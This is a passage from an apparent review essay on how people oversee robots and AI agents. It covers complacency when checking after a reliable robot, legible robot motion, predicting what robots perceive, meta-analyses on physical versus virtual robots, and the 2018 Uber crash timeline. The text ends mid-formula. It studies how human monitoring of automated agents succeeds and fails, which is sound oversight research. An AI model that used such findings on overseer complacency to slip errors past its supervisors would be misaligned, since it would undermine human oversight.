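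A human first checker can have the same effect, though not always. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes a 1997 experiment in which people spent less time checking a document and missed more errors if a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, but not if the reviewer was less reliable. In Cymek's own experiment, people searched blurred images for the letter E, guided by marks that supposedly came from another person. When the marks stopped in the last block, they found 3.05 of the nine targets on average, almost the same as the 3.21 found by people working alone.

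Because the tasks differed, and so did the way the partner failed, this is only weak evidence that people are less attentive with a robot than with a human partner. The supposed human stopped marking anything, which people may have noticed, while Panda went on marking 19 of the 24 defects, so its lapse was easy to miss. In 2020, Onnasch and Panayotidis made a direct comparison and found no difference in performance when people filled gift bags alone, with a person or with a robot.

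No published experiment appears to have kept the inspection task and the marks the same and varied only whether the marks came from a robot or from software. Cymek and colleagues chose a robot because they expected a physical machine to produce stronger social effects, and they recommend testing an AI without a body. A good test would have four groups: people working alone, people checking after a program, people checking after a visible robot, and people checking after a robot in another room. Comparing the program group with the robot groups would show what the robot adds, and comparing the two robot groups would show whether its presence matters.

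The closest comparison between an AI alone and an AI with a robot is *RoboBlockly Studio* (2026), in which students wrote simple programs with help from a conversational AI, either with or without a robot that carried out the program. Students without the robot often relied on the AI to point out errors. Those with the robot tended to watch it first, notice where it went wrong and then ask the AI a more specific question. For example, they could see the robot fail when a program sent it across a collapsed part of a model ruin. The robot helped students find mistakes for themselves, but those mistakes were in their own programs, not in the AI's work. Panda's movements gave inspectors no such help, because a robot arm looks the same whether or not it has missed a scratch.

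### Inspecting less on a real production line

The laboratory participants kept searching nearly the whole board, but factory workers may search less. In *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*, Ünal, Okasha and colleagues (2026) installed a robot arm with a camera on a Turkish production line for kitchen hoods. Its software identified defects with about 85% accuracy. Workers looked at the product 82% less often than before, found the job less mentally demanding and took 61 seconds per unit instead of 82. The factory also reduced the workers at the station from three to one.

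Ünal and colleagues considered 85% accuracy acceptable for a trial because a worker checks every region the software flags. This check catches false alarms, such as the illuminated buttons that the software mistook for defects on white hoods, but not defects that the software fails to flag. The researchers do not report how many defects both the robot and the worker missed. The number may be small, since most of the software's errors were false alarms. However, the savings came largely from the worker looking less, which leaves fewer chances to catch defects the software missed.

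Some changes to how people check the work might restore part of the lost accuracy. Kunar and Watson tried warning people that the software could make them miss a cancer. A mild warning had no effect, but a stronger one with explicit instructions reduced both misses and false alarms when the software was wrong. When only one image in ten contained a target, which is closer to real screening, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but not misses.

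Explanations can also help skilled workers. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), Siemens factory workers inspected pictures of electronic products using software that scored each product's quality. Workers who saw only the score overruled 86.4% of the software's wrong judgments and 6.5% of its right ones. Workers who also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect overruled 96.9% of the wrong judgments and 1.4% of the right ones. The heatmap raised d′ from about 2.6 to 4.1 with little change in bias. But when radiologists used similar heatmaps on chest X-rays, they overruled fewer of the software's wrong judgments (50.8% instead of 57.7%) and fewer of its right ones.

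Another option is to hide the first checker's results until the second has finished. Cymek describes a simulated chemical plant where people had several tasks at once. Second checkers checked substantially less if they could see a reliable partner's results, but not if the results were hidden. In the letter search, however, teams found about as many targets either way. Hiding a robot's marks would also require the person to search every board from scratch, which would lose much of the time the robot was supposed to save.

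### A warehouse crane on a screen and in virtual reality

*Validating Trust in Human-Robot Interaction Through Virtual Reality* (Rodriguez, Deep and colleagues, 2023) came closer to isolating the effect of a robot's form. In the study, 119 people worked as quality inspectors in a simulated warehouse, either on an ordinary computer screen or in virtual reality. A robotic crane placed each package in front of the participant, who used a blurry scanner to judge whether it contained the right item and initially decided whether to send or reject it. The crane then sounded an alarm if it had detected the wrong item, and the participant could change the decision. Each person worked through four blocks of 24 orders, in which the crane was right 100%, 91%, 75% or 50% of the time. Halfway through each block, they received a report on their speed and accuracy.

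The paper uses "reliance" and "compliance" as research on warning systems does. Reliance means sending a package when there is no alarm, and compliance means rejecting one when there is. Both measure agreement with the crane, whether or not it is right. People may agree with it because their own scan led them to the same answer, so neither measure shows how often the crane changed someone's mind.

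Both measures varied with the crane's reliability, and Rodriguez and colleagues found no effect of virtual reality on either. After the halfway report in the 91% block, people sent more packages when there was no alarm and rejected fewer when there was one, so they had become more willing to send packages whatever the crane indicated. In the 50% block, they became more willing to reject them. Learning to follow the 91% crane more closely should have raised both measures, so people did not simply learn to follow a good crane and ignore a bad one.

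The scoring system may explain part of this. For an instant decision, people gained 5 points for sending a correct package and 2 for rejecting a wrong one. They lost 1 point for sending a wrong package and none for rejecting a correct one. If p is the chance that the package is correct, sending it earns more on average when

5p − (1 − p) > 2(1 − p),

which means when p is above 3/8. After ten seconds, the rewards had shrunk and the penalties had grown, so p had to be above 5/8. People who sped up after the halfway report therefore had a reason to send more packages, even if their trust in the crane had not changed.

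Rodriguez and colleagues also conclude that people deferred more to the crane in virtual reality, but they found no significant overall difference between virtual reality and the screen. They inferred deferral from speed, counting each time someone scanned a package and completed the order in under two seconds in total. Deferral by this measure rose after the halfway report. The rise appeared larger in virtual reality, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The paper's results section correctly calls the larger rise "near-significant", but its conclusion calls it statistically significant. The test also seems to have included only about 27 of the 119 participants, judging by its degrees of freedom, and the paper does not explain why.

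Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret. People may have decided quickly because they trusted the crane, because the scan was clear, or because they were guessing to save time. People in virtual reality picked up objects with hand controllers while the others used a mouse, so two seconds may not represent the same amount of thought in both groups. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that embodiment could lead to more accurate deferrals, but they do not report whether the crane was right on the orders that people completed quickly.

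Virtual reality also changed how people experienced the whole warehouse, including the packages and the scanner, not only the crane, and neither version had a physical robot. Placing information in a person's surroundings can affect their judgment even without a robot. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), 32 people had to pick out targets quickly with an AI's help. They accepted more of the AI's errors when an augmented-reality display showed its information as if they could see through the walls than when they used a flat map. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they partly attribute the result to how realistic the display looked.

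## Predicting what a robot will do next

When a robot fetches things, the mistake may be in the movement itself, whereas Panda's movements could not reveal a missed scratch. If the arm is heading for the wrong bottle, an overseer who notices early can stop it before it gets there. This is the best argument that a body helps people understand an agent, because a text-only agent gives no such ongoing evidence of its next step unless it prints its plans.

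### Making the goal obvious early

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an onlooker who already knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it lets an onlooker who doesn't know the goal infer it early. The two can conflict when objects stand close together, because a hand reaching straight for one bottle is also moving almost straight toward its neighbour for much of the way.

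Their model assumes that onlookers expect a robot to move efficiently. For each object the robot might want, the onlooker considers how much of a detour the movement so far would be. The bigger the detour, the less likely that object is the goal. The fuller account by Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, gives a formula that amounts to this:

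P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−D(G))

D(G) = C(S→Q) + V(Q→G) − V(S→G)

S is where the hand started, Q is where it is now and G is a possible goal. C is the cost of the path travelled so far, and V is the lowest possible cost of getting from one point to another. D(G) is the extra cost of the detour if G is the goal. P(G) is how likely G seemed before the robot moved. ∝ means the results must be scaled to add up to 1.

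Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, and both seem equally likely targets at first. The robot is reaching for the right-hand one. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example gives each path a penalty of one unit for every 5 cm of its length. (Dragan and Srinivasa used a penalty based on squared speed.) The hand can go straight to the cup, or it can swing out, reaching 8 cm to the right after moving 10 cm forward and 12 cm to the right after 20 cm.

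| Distance forward | Probability of the right-hand cup, straight path | Probability of the right-hand cup, curved path |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 58% | 73% |
| 20 cm | 71% | 87% |

Halfway along the straight path, the robot's hand has made no detour if it is going to the right-hand cup and a detour of only 4.4 cm if it is going to the left-hand one. On the curved path, the detours are 2.4 cm and 12.1 cm. The curved path is a worse route to either cup, but it is so much worse for the left-hand cup that an observer can tell the hand is going to the right-hand one. The curve makes the robot's path about 6% longer.

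To plan a legible movement, the computer starts with the efficient path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the probability that an observer would assign to the true goal, giving more weight to the early part of the movement. This calculation can produce an exaggerated curve without anyone programming the exaggeration. When three objects stand in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because swinging to either side would suggest a neighbouring object.

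### How much sooner people recognise the goal

Dragan and Srinivasa report an online experiment with 432 people. Some of them watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching toward one of two objects, and stopped the video when they thought they knew which object it was. Their scores, which combined speed and correctness, averaged 6.75 with the legible path and 5.73 with the predictable one. Random guessing would have scored about 2.5. The difference between the paths was statistically significant, but the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

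The formula also depends on knowing what onlookers consider efficient. People did not find HERB's straight reach any more expected than its curved one. When the researchers asked five other people how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle, they got five different answers. One expected the hand to come from the side because it looked big enough to knock over the other object, and another thought the robot could move only one joint at a time.

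Too much exaggeration can also mislead observers. In a second experiment, 297 people watched a dot follow one of seven paths, from straight to extremely curved. Scores rose with moderate exaggeration and then levelled off. Another 90 people then saw only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the extreme path were more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither object. An overseer with that impression might stop a robot that was working properly.

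These videos show that movement can reveal a goal, but a dot moving on a screen can do this too, so the mover doesn't need a physical body. The researchers also didn't compare the movement with a caption naming the object, which might have let people identify the goal sooner.

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had eighteen participants fill tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people recognised the goal 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. They did not finish the order significantly sooner, partly because some of them hesitated and looked back at the robot to check their guess, though that check may be worth the time for someone overseeing a robot.

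A third version of the robot used an ordinary planner that avoids collisions but ignores onlookers. The researchers chose the least legible path from a small set that it produced. The arm twisted about before reaching the cup, and some people saw a purpose in this. One said the robot seemed to have "a mind of its own", another said it had tricked them, and a couple of people rated this version the most intelligent of the three. People apparently infer intentions from a robot's movement even when the movement is a by-product of random search.

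People's impressions of their own understanding were also unreliable. Participants tended to rate the legible motion as the one they would have expected, although it was less direct. When 16 other people watched videos without having to guess the goal, they chose the predictable motion as the better match to their expectations about 70% of the time. Ratings of whether a robot moved as expected may therefore partly measure how easy the robot was to work with.

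### Correcting a robot arm by hand

The tea robot always fetched the right cup, so nobody had to catch a mistake. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested oversight much more directly. Sixty people each supervised a real robot arm as it made 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. They could push the arm onto a better course whenever they liked. They believed that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, it followed a fixed plan and everyone received the full payment.

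Without help, the robot would have succeeded on 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the rest. Its movement was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading. In the misleading version, it moved early on toward a hole it was not going to use. Each combination of success rate and movement type had ten participants.

The style of movement had no significant effect on how accurately people corrected the robot. With only 20 people per style, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but people may also have stepped in too late for the style to matter. With legible or predictable motion, they typically did so when the arm had 16% or less of its path left, and only about 4% with the less competent robot. By then, almost any movement makes the goal clear. Legible motion gives information early, so it should help most when an overseer has to act early, for instance because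 the arm is carrying something heavy or stopping takes time.

The robot's competence made a clear difference. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published group averages, with each correction counted as a flagged error.

| | Robot that succeeds 25% of the time | Robot that succeeds 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty movements left uncorrected | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Sound movements corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |
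| Sensitivity, d′ | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Bias, c | 0.42 | −0.31 |

Both groups were about equally good at telling faulty movements from sound ones, but the group with the better robot objected much more readily. This is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues predicted, and it goes against the rule that an overseer should need more evidence before objecting when errors are rare. The researchers suggest that people held the competent robot to a high standard and gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness is another possible explanation, since the worse robot needed a push on 48 attempts and the better one on only 16.

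The result also differs from that of the circuit-board inspection, in which people seemed less alert when they checked after a reliable robot. The robot arm made its errors in full view, and even at its best it failed on a quarter of its attempts. In the inspection, Panda's omissions were rare and left nothing to see. A body may help against complacency when it makes errors visible, but one experiment with each kind of error isn't enough to establish that.

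### Showing what the robot cannot do

When a robot stops halfway through a job, its overseer has to work out what it was trying to do and why it stopped. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) designed movements to show both. Their method covers tasks in which the robot's hand reaches a point and can't go any further, such as lifting a cup that is too heavy.

The robot's hand stays still while the rest of its body moves as the hand would have moved. The robot keeps hold of the heavy cup and raises its elbow. When a shelf won't budge, the robot keeps its hand against it and moves its elbow, shoulder and base forward. The computer searches for a pose that shifts these other parts as far as possible in the direction the hand should have gone, and it heavily penalizes movement in the wrong direction. The robot makes this movement three times, and each return is slower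 than the attempt.

The researchers tested the method online by showing 120 people videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. Half saw the new movements, and the others saw an established alternative, in which the robot draws its hand back and repeats the failed action.

| | Repeated failure | Expressive movement |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the correct goal first | 60% | 95% |
| Average rank of the correct cause, out of five | 3.02 | 1.98 |

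The gain in recognising the goal was largest for the two pushing tasks. A hand resting on a shelf could mean many things, whereas a hand around a cup already suggests lifting. Knowing why a robot failed matters because an overseer can empty a heavy cup, but a crashed program needs a technician. However, some causes can't be told apart from the movements, which look the same whether the cup is too heavy or the robot is too weak. The researchers accepted both as plausible answers.

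After seeing both versions, people also rated the expressive robot as more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it again. Both robots had failed at the same task, so the extra trust did not reflect greater ability. People could still reasonably prefer a machine whose failures are easier to understand, as long as they don't infer that it will fail less often.

The method works only after the robot has detected that it is stuck. A robot that picks up the wrong cup without detecting the mistake will not signal it. Kwon and colleagues also note that the method's movements cannot communicate problems with grasping or perception.

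### What the robot has detected

If a delivery robot rolling toward a worker in a warehouse aisle has detected her, it will soon brake; otherwise, it will hit her. Its path may clearly show where it is heading, but may be the same for the next few metres in both cases, so she couldn't tell from the path whether the robot will stop.

Thellman and Ziemke argue in *The Perceptual Belief Problem* that people can't explain a robot's behaviour reliably unless they can judge what it has registered about its surroundings. They call this information the robot's perceptual beliefs, a term that need not imply the robot has a mind. Judging this is difficult because most people don't know how a particular robot's sensors work. A camera on a humanoid's face looks like an eye, but the robot may miss things a person would see, or detect things a person wouldn't.

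In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) measured how well people predict a robot's actions. Participants watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, facing two baskets, one of which held a ball. An experimenter drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other basket. Someone then asked the robot where the ball was, and an eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms participants looked at before it pointed.

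When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who looked at an arm expected the robot to point to the old basket, as a person who had not seen the switch would. When the curtain was transparent, they split six to four, so they seemed unsure whether the robot could see through it.

The robot then did the opposite of what a human would do. It pointed correctly when the curtain was opaque and incorrectly when it was transparent. Only 26% of people's first predictions were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. After they had seen the robot answer once, 64% were right, and over the next three trials between 69% and 75% were. People can therefore learn a robot's peculiarities by watching it, and much of the learning came from a single example. But more than a quarter of predictions were still wrong on the fifth trial, and a warehouse robot could cause a collision the first time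 it does something unexpected.

Telling people about the robot's abilities in advance might avoid that. In their last experiment, Thellman and Ziemke showed one group a sentence before each video, such as one saying that the robot could see through structures opaque to humans. This group got 24 of 38 predictions right (63%), compared with 16 of 36 (44%) for people who got no information. The difference was not statistically significant, and they concluded that verbal information might not help much.

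The data do not justify much pessimism. A 95% confidence interval calculated from those counts runs from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 41. The information did significantly improve predictions when the curtain was opaque. The experiment had too little data because in a typical trial only about four in ten participants looked at either arm before the robot moved.

The sentences came from the researchers, not the robot, and described the robot's general abilities rather than explaining a particular choice. People also did not have to act on their predictions of its behaviour. Still, unlike the evacuation robots' messages, these sentences could be judged by whether people's predictions came true.

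Newer robots may be harder to predict. Some run on vision-language-action models, in which a neural network turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The legibility formula needs a list of possible goals and a score for each path, and engineers may not be able to extract either from such a network. None of the robots in these experiments worked this way, so the results may not apply to robots that do.

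### Guarding servers with patrol robots

An overseer often can't watch a robot move because it is in another room. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with 28 people acting as security guards. The guards had to protect computer servers in two university buildings from people playing hackers and keep the servers from overheating. Small wheeled robots patrolled the server rooms, sent video to a monitoring room and alerted the guard's phone when they detected a hacker.

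Half the participants walked around the real buildings, while the other half did the same job in a copy on a computer screen, with the same patrol routes and a character that moved at each person's measured walking speed. Everyone completed three 15-minute sessions. The researchers paused each session four times to ask about the current state of the servers and what would happen next, which is a direct test of situation awareness.

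In the final session, the groups did not differ significantly in trust, situation awareness or performance. Their average scores for keeping hackers out were 0.88 in the real buildings and 0.91 in the on-screen copy. People in the real buildings found the work more physically demanding, while those using the copy found it more mentally demanding.

With 14 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The scores therefore give little reason to think that real robots greatly improve or damage an overseer's awareness, but the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

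In interviews, participants in the real buildings tended to describe the robots as limited tools. One called them "glorified security cameras" and another called them pagers. Even when a robot had sent an alert, they often preferred to confirm the intrusion with their own eyes. Participants in the virtual version spoke more confidently of the robots' reliability and more often called them assistants or teammates. If sharing a building with a robot makes people treat it as a tool whose alerts need checking, physical presence might protect against over-reliance, contrary to the worry that it makes people defer to the robot.

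This contrast calls for caution because the two researchers who sorted the interview comments knew which version each person had used and were looking for differences between the versions. They also worked through all the real-building transcripts before the virtual ones. Dallas and colleagues illustrate the contrast with quotations but do not report how many people in each group expressed each view.

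Even in the real buildings, people spent most of their time away from the robots, watching the robots' camera feeds in the monitoring room. People in the virtual version patrolled more often. Several complained that their character walked too slowly, which gave them a reason to keep moving in case a hacker appeared. The effort of walking could therefore explain the different strategies, even if both groups thought of the robots in the same way.

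It is also unclear whether the people who wanted to check the alerts were better overseers. Going to look makes sense if a robot sometimes raises false alarms, but it wastes time if the alerts are always right. Dallas and colleagues did not vary the robots' reliability or report how often each group checked an alert, so the interviews can't show which group's reliance better matched the robots' reliability.

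## What the pooled studies show

Many experiments on robots' bodies are not much bigger than the server-guarding one, so combining their results should give a clearer answer. Several research groups have done this, but their conclusions seem to conflict. Some found that physically present robots are clearly better, one found no significant difference, and another found that the result depends on whether researchers measure opinions or behaviour.

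### Counting which way the results point

Li surveyed 33 works that compared physical robots with virtual characters or with robots on video. Robots in the room were more persuasive than either screen version, and people viewed them more positively. People also performed better with a robot in the room than with one on video. But people responded similarly to robots and virtual characters when both appeared on a screen, so Li concluded that presence matters more than physical form.

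Li used vote counting, which means looking at the direction of each result without averaging the effect sizes. Deng and colleagues did the same with 65 experiments published between 2003 and 2017.

| What the experiments measured | Favoured the physical robot | No clear difference | Favoured the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception of the agent | 43 | 7 | 7 |
| Task performance | 37 | 12 | 3 |

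Deng and colleagues report that 57 experiments measured performance, but their counts add up to 52, which also fits the percentage they report. Across both kinds of measure, 41 of the 65 experiments wholly favoured the physical robot, and only four were mostly or wholly against it.

Such a lopsided count suggests that bodies make some difference, but it doesn't show how much. It also counts every experiment equally, regardless of size. Suppose two experiments with 20 people each find a correlation of 0.5 between having a body and some benefit, while a third with 200 people finds none. Two of the three experiments favor a body, but the average correlation, weighted by the number of people, is only 0.08.

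Another problem is that 24 of the 65 experiments had fewer than 30 participants, according to Deng and colleagues. An experiment with 15 people in each of two groups has only about a 26% chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation, so most such experiments would miss the effect and count as "no clear difference".

That makes 43 favourable results out of 57 surprisingly high. The true effects may be large, or researchers may have had each person try both versions, which makes smaller differences detectable. Journals may also have been more likely to publish positive results, or researchers may have tested for an effect in several ways. If the same 30-person experiment used five independent questionnaires, the chance of at least one significant result in the robot's favour would be about 78%.

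Deng and colleagues suggest that noisy data or other features of the experiments may explain the neutral results on perception. That is possible, but noise can also produce favourable results, which they do not discount in the same way.

A result counted in favor of a physical body can also be a sign of worse oversight. Deng and colleagues counted people's greater willingness to throw away books for the robot Nico as better task performance, although nobody established that the books should have been thrown away.

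Deng and colleagues think an agent without a body should suffice when a task involves a lot of information and little social rapport, as at an information kiosk. Checking an AI agent's output is usually closer to this kind of task than to keeping someone company. Even so, *Responsible Personalisation* cites their count as evidence that a physical body improves how people perceive an agent and can improve performance.

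### Averaging the effects of human-likeness

A meta-analysis puts the results of many experiments on a common scale and averages them, usually giving more weight to larger ones. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 187 effect sizes on human-like robots from 78 studies with about 6,000 people.

Human-like features had a medium-sized positive effect overall, but most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot, and there was no positive effect on task performance. A face and arms may make a better impression without helping people do the task. Studies of human-likeness also don't necessarily test the effect of having a body, because researchers can vary human-likeness using pictures alone.

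*Embodiment Matters in Social HRI Research* (2023), a paper on human-robot interaction (HRI) by the same researchers, examined that complication. It found that studies using depicted robots can overstate the effect of human-likeness on subjective outcomes, such as ratings, and understate its effect on objective ones, such as behaviour. An online experiment with pictures might therefore overstate how much a friendly face would make people like a robot in person, and miss a change in what they do.

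This could also explain why the earlier meta-analysis found no significant difference between physical and depicted robots, as Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) note in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*. If pictures exaggerate one kind of effect and hide the other, the two errors partly cancel when researchers average all the outcomes. But experiments with physical robots often differ from picture studies in their tasks and participants too, so the pictures may not be the cause.

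### The same robot, in the room or not

Esterwood and colleagues avoided much of this problem by including only studies that compared the same type of robot in the room and on a screen or in virtual reality. They found 77 relevant publications, sorted the outcomes into 16 groups and pooled three of them: how human-like the robot seemed, social presence (the feeling that it was a real social actor) and engagement. Some experiments measured engagement with questionnaires and others by observing behaviour.

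| Outcome | Experiments | People | Average correlation, r | 95% confidence interval | Variation beyond chance, I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 11 | 642 | −0.015 | −0.18 to 0.15 | 64% |
| Social presence | 9 | 376 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 | 79% |
| Engagement | 9 | 402 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 | 75% |

A negative correlation appears to mean that the robot scored lower when it was not in the room. None of the three averages differed significantly from zero, and Esterwood and colleagues concluded that non-physical robots are "viable alternatives" for research.

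The last column gives I², the share of the variation between experiments that chance does not explain. It is high for all three outcomes, so the averages probably combine situations in which presence matters with others in which it doesn't. For engagement, the published figures imply that the true correlation varies between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.26, which would put it between −0.45 and 0.07 in roughly two-thirds of settings. A designer choosing a robot for a particular job therefore can't assume that the average applies.

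The results varied widely even after the researchers removed outliers, including three of the 12 experiments on social presence. They report that keeping the outliers in did not significantly change the results. They also found little sign of publication bias, but a test based on nine or 11 experiments could easily miss it.

Averaging screens with virtual reality may also have hidden a difference. For social presence, the correlation was −0.25 when the alternative was a screen (95% confidence interval −0.57 to 0.04) and almost exactly zero when it was virtual reality. Only four experiments used virtual reality, so the difference may be due to chance. But most people who oversee an agent from a distance use a screen, so the screen estimate is more relevant to them.

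### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of equivalence

A significance test checks whether the data would be unlikely if there were no difference. When an experiment or meta-analysis is too small, the data can be equally consistent with no difference and a large one.

The engagement result illustrates this. For two groups of equal size, a correlation r corresponds to a difference of

2r / √(1 − r²)

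standard deviations. The average of −0.19 is therefore a disadvantage of about 0.4 standard deviations for the robot outside the room. The confidence interval runs from a disadvantage of 0.9, which psychologists would call large, to an advantage of less than 0.1. Most of that range favours the physical robot, and the result missed statistical significance fairly narrowly, with an implied p-value of about 0.09.

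To show that two versions are equivalent, researchers must first set the largest difference they would consider negligible. The entire confidence interval must then fall within that limit. If the limit were a correlation of 0.2 in either direction (about 0.4 standard deviations), human-likeness would pass, but social presence and engagement would not. With a limit of 0.1, all three would fail. Esterwood and colleagues acknowledge that factors other than embodiment may have produced their null result.

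Bayesian methods can also distinguish evidence of no difference from a lack of evidence, by comparing how well the data fit a model with no effect and a model with one. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) used these methods in a meta-analysis of 146 studies that compared artificial partners with human partners who performed equally well.

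They found no significant difference in behavioural trust (such as relying on a partner under uncertainty) or subjective trust (such as rating the partner as reliable). The Bayesian analysis found strong evidence that behavioural trust did not differ on average, but the evidence on subjective trust was ambiguous. The artificial partners included chatbots, virtual humans and robots, so these results don't show whether a body matters. Esterwood and colleagues' data would need a similar Bayesian analysis to support a claim that physical and non-physical robots are interchangeable.

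### Where the reviews actually conflict

The reviews draw on overlapping evidence but disagree partly because they combine it differently. Esterwood and colleagues added 58 records from the surveys by Li and by Deng and colleagues to their own search. A meta-analysis can include only studies with usable statistics, whereas a vote count needs only the direction of each study's result. Only 10 to 12 studies had enough data for each of the three pooled outcomes, before outliers were removed.

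The surveys also differ in which comparisons they included. Li included experiments that compared a physical robot with a virtual character, and the two can differ in appearance as well as physical presence. Esterwood and colleagues excluded experiments in which the two robots were drastically different. Some of the advantage the earlier surveys found may therefore have come from the physical robot being better designed or more appealing.

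Esterwood and colleagues did not pool results on persuasion, so they do not contradict Li's finding that robots in the room are more persuasive. That finding may be right even if people find the same robot equally human-like on a screen. The two reviews disagree about social presence and engagement, but the intervals for those outcomes are wide enough to include a sizeable advantage for the physical robot.

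Esterwood and colleagues also say that their results contradict the 2023 paper by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, which found stronger objective effects with physical robots. But their own estimate for objective measures of engagement, −0.17 with an interval from −0.61 to 0.26, is based on five experiments and is too imprecise to be strong evidence against that finding.

The two papers' findings can also both be true of the same robots, because they concern different effects. Suppose that when the robots are in the room, people catch 60 of a plain robot's 100 errors and 64 of a human-like robot's, but on video they catch 62 of either robot's. Human-likeness then has an effect only in the room, as one would expect from the 2023 paper. But the average is 62 in both settings, so presence has no overall effect.

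### No pooled estimate of missed errors

None of these reviews pooled results on error detection or on how well people's reliance matched an agent's reliability, and no later meta-analysis appears to have done so for different forms of embodiment. Zhou and colleagues' measure of behavioural trust comes closest, but relying on a partner is good oversight only when the partner is right.

The pooled results give another reason not to substitute ratings for behaviour. On average, people considered artificial partners less competent than equally capable humans, but did not rely on them less. The smart-speaker experiment in *Responsible Personalisation* found a similar split. Trust ratings did not differ significantly, but people were more willing to continue using the robot after a failure. A meta-analysis of trust ratings would not detect this willingness to keep using a faulty machine, even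 though it might worry an overseer's employer.

Researchers who measure appropriate reliance have mostly studied agents without bodies. In the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants judged hotel reviews, identified birds, approved loans or chose drug prescriptions, among other tasks. None of the listed tasks involved a robot or an avatar. Participants in 20 of the studies were mostly laypeople or crowd workers. The search focused on "human-AI decision-making", so it could have missed robotics experiments that use other terms, such as the one in which people corrected a robot arm by hand. Even so, researchers who vary an agent's body seem to have worked largely separately from those who count the errors people accept.

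Pooling the few relevant experiments would be difficult because researchers calculate over-reliance in different ways. One formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides the number of times people abandoned a right answer by the number of times they disagreed with the AI. Another approach divides that number by only the disagreements in which the AI was wrong. In the drone-strike experiment, the same behaviour would give an over-reliance rate of about 38% by the first method and 53% by the second.

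Authors could avoid this by publishing four counts for each form of the agent: wrong outputs flagged, wrong outputs accepted, right outputs flagged and right outputs accepted. Reviewers could then calculate sensitivity and bias the same way for every experiment and test whether a body changes either one.

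## Supervising driverless cars from the seat and from a distance

In most of the experiments described so far, an overseer who missed an error lost points, chocolates or an imaginary battle. A driverless car can kill someone within seconds, so its overseer has to notice a problem and brake while there is still room to stop.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, and nothing blocked her view of the woman.

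### The last six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar sensors measure distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator's gaze |
|---|---|---|
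| 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Moved down toward the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detected her, but the system classified her as a vehicle | Down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detected an unknown object, which the system treated as stationary | Down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Down |
| 1.5 | Treated her as an unknown object partly in the car's path and planned to steer around it | Down |
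| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and suppressed braking for one second | Down, then up to the road at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and started to plan a gradual slowdown | On the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control when the operator turned the wheel | On the road |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system tracked the woman for more than five seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that she was walking across the road. Uber's software also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

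When the system finally predicted a collision, avoiding it would have required harder braking than the software allowed. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second in such cases so that false alarms would not cause violent braking. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car made no sound to alert her when it began.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly to keep the two sets of radar from interfering with each other. This left the operator as the only remaining safeguard. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three.

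The car's movement did little to help the operator notice the error. It kept a nearly steady speed, as it might have done if it had recognised the woman and was going to brake a moment later. The tablet beside the wheel showed the route and the car's progress along it. To discover the error in time, the operator had to see the woman and realise that the car was not responding to her.

### How much time an attentive person had

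An overseer's time budget is the time she can spend noticing a hazard and deciding what to do before it is too late to stop. If the hazard is a distance d ahead, the car's speed is v and its braking deceleration is a, the budget is

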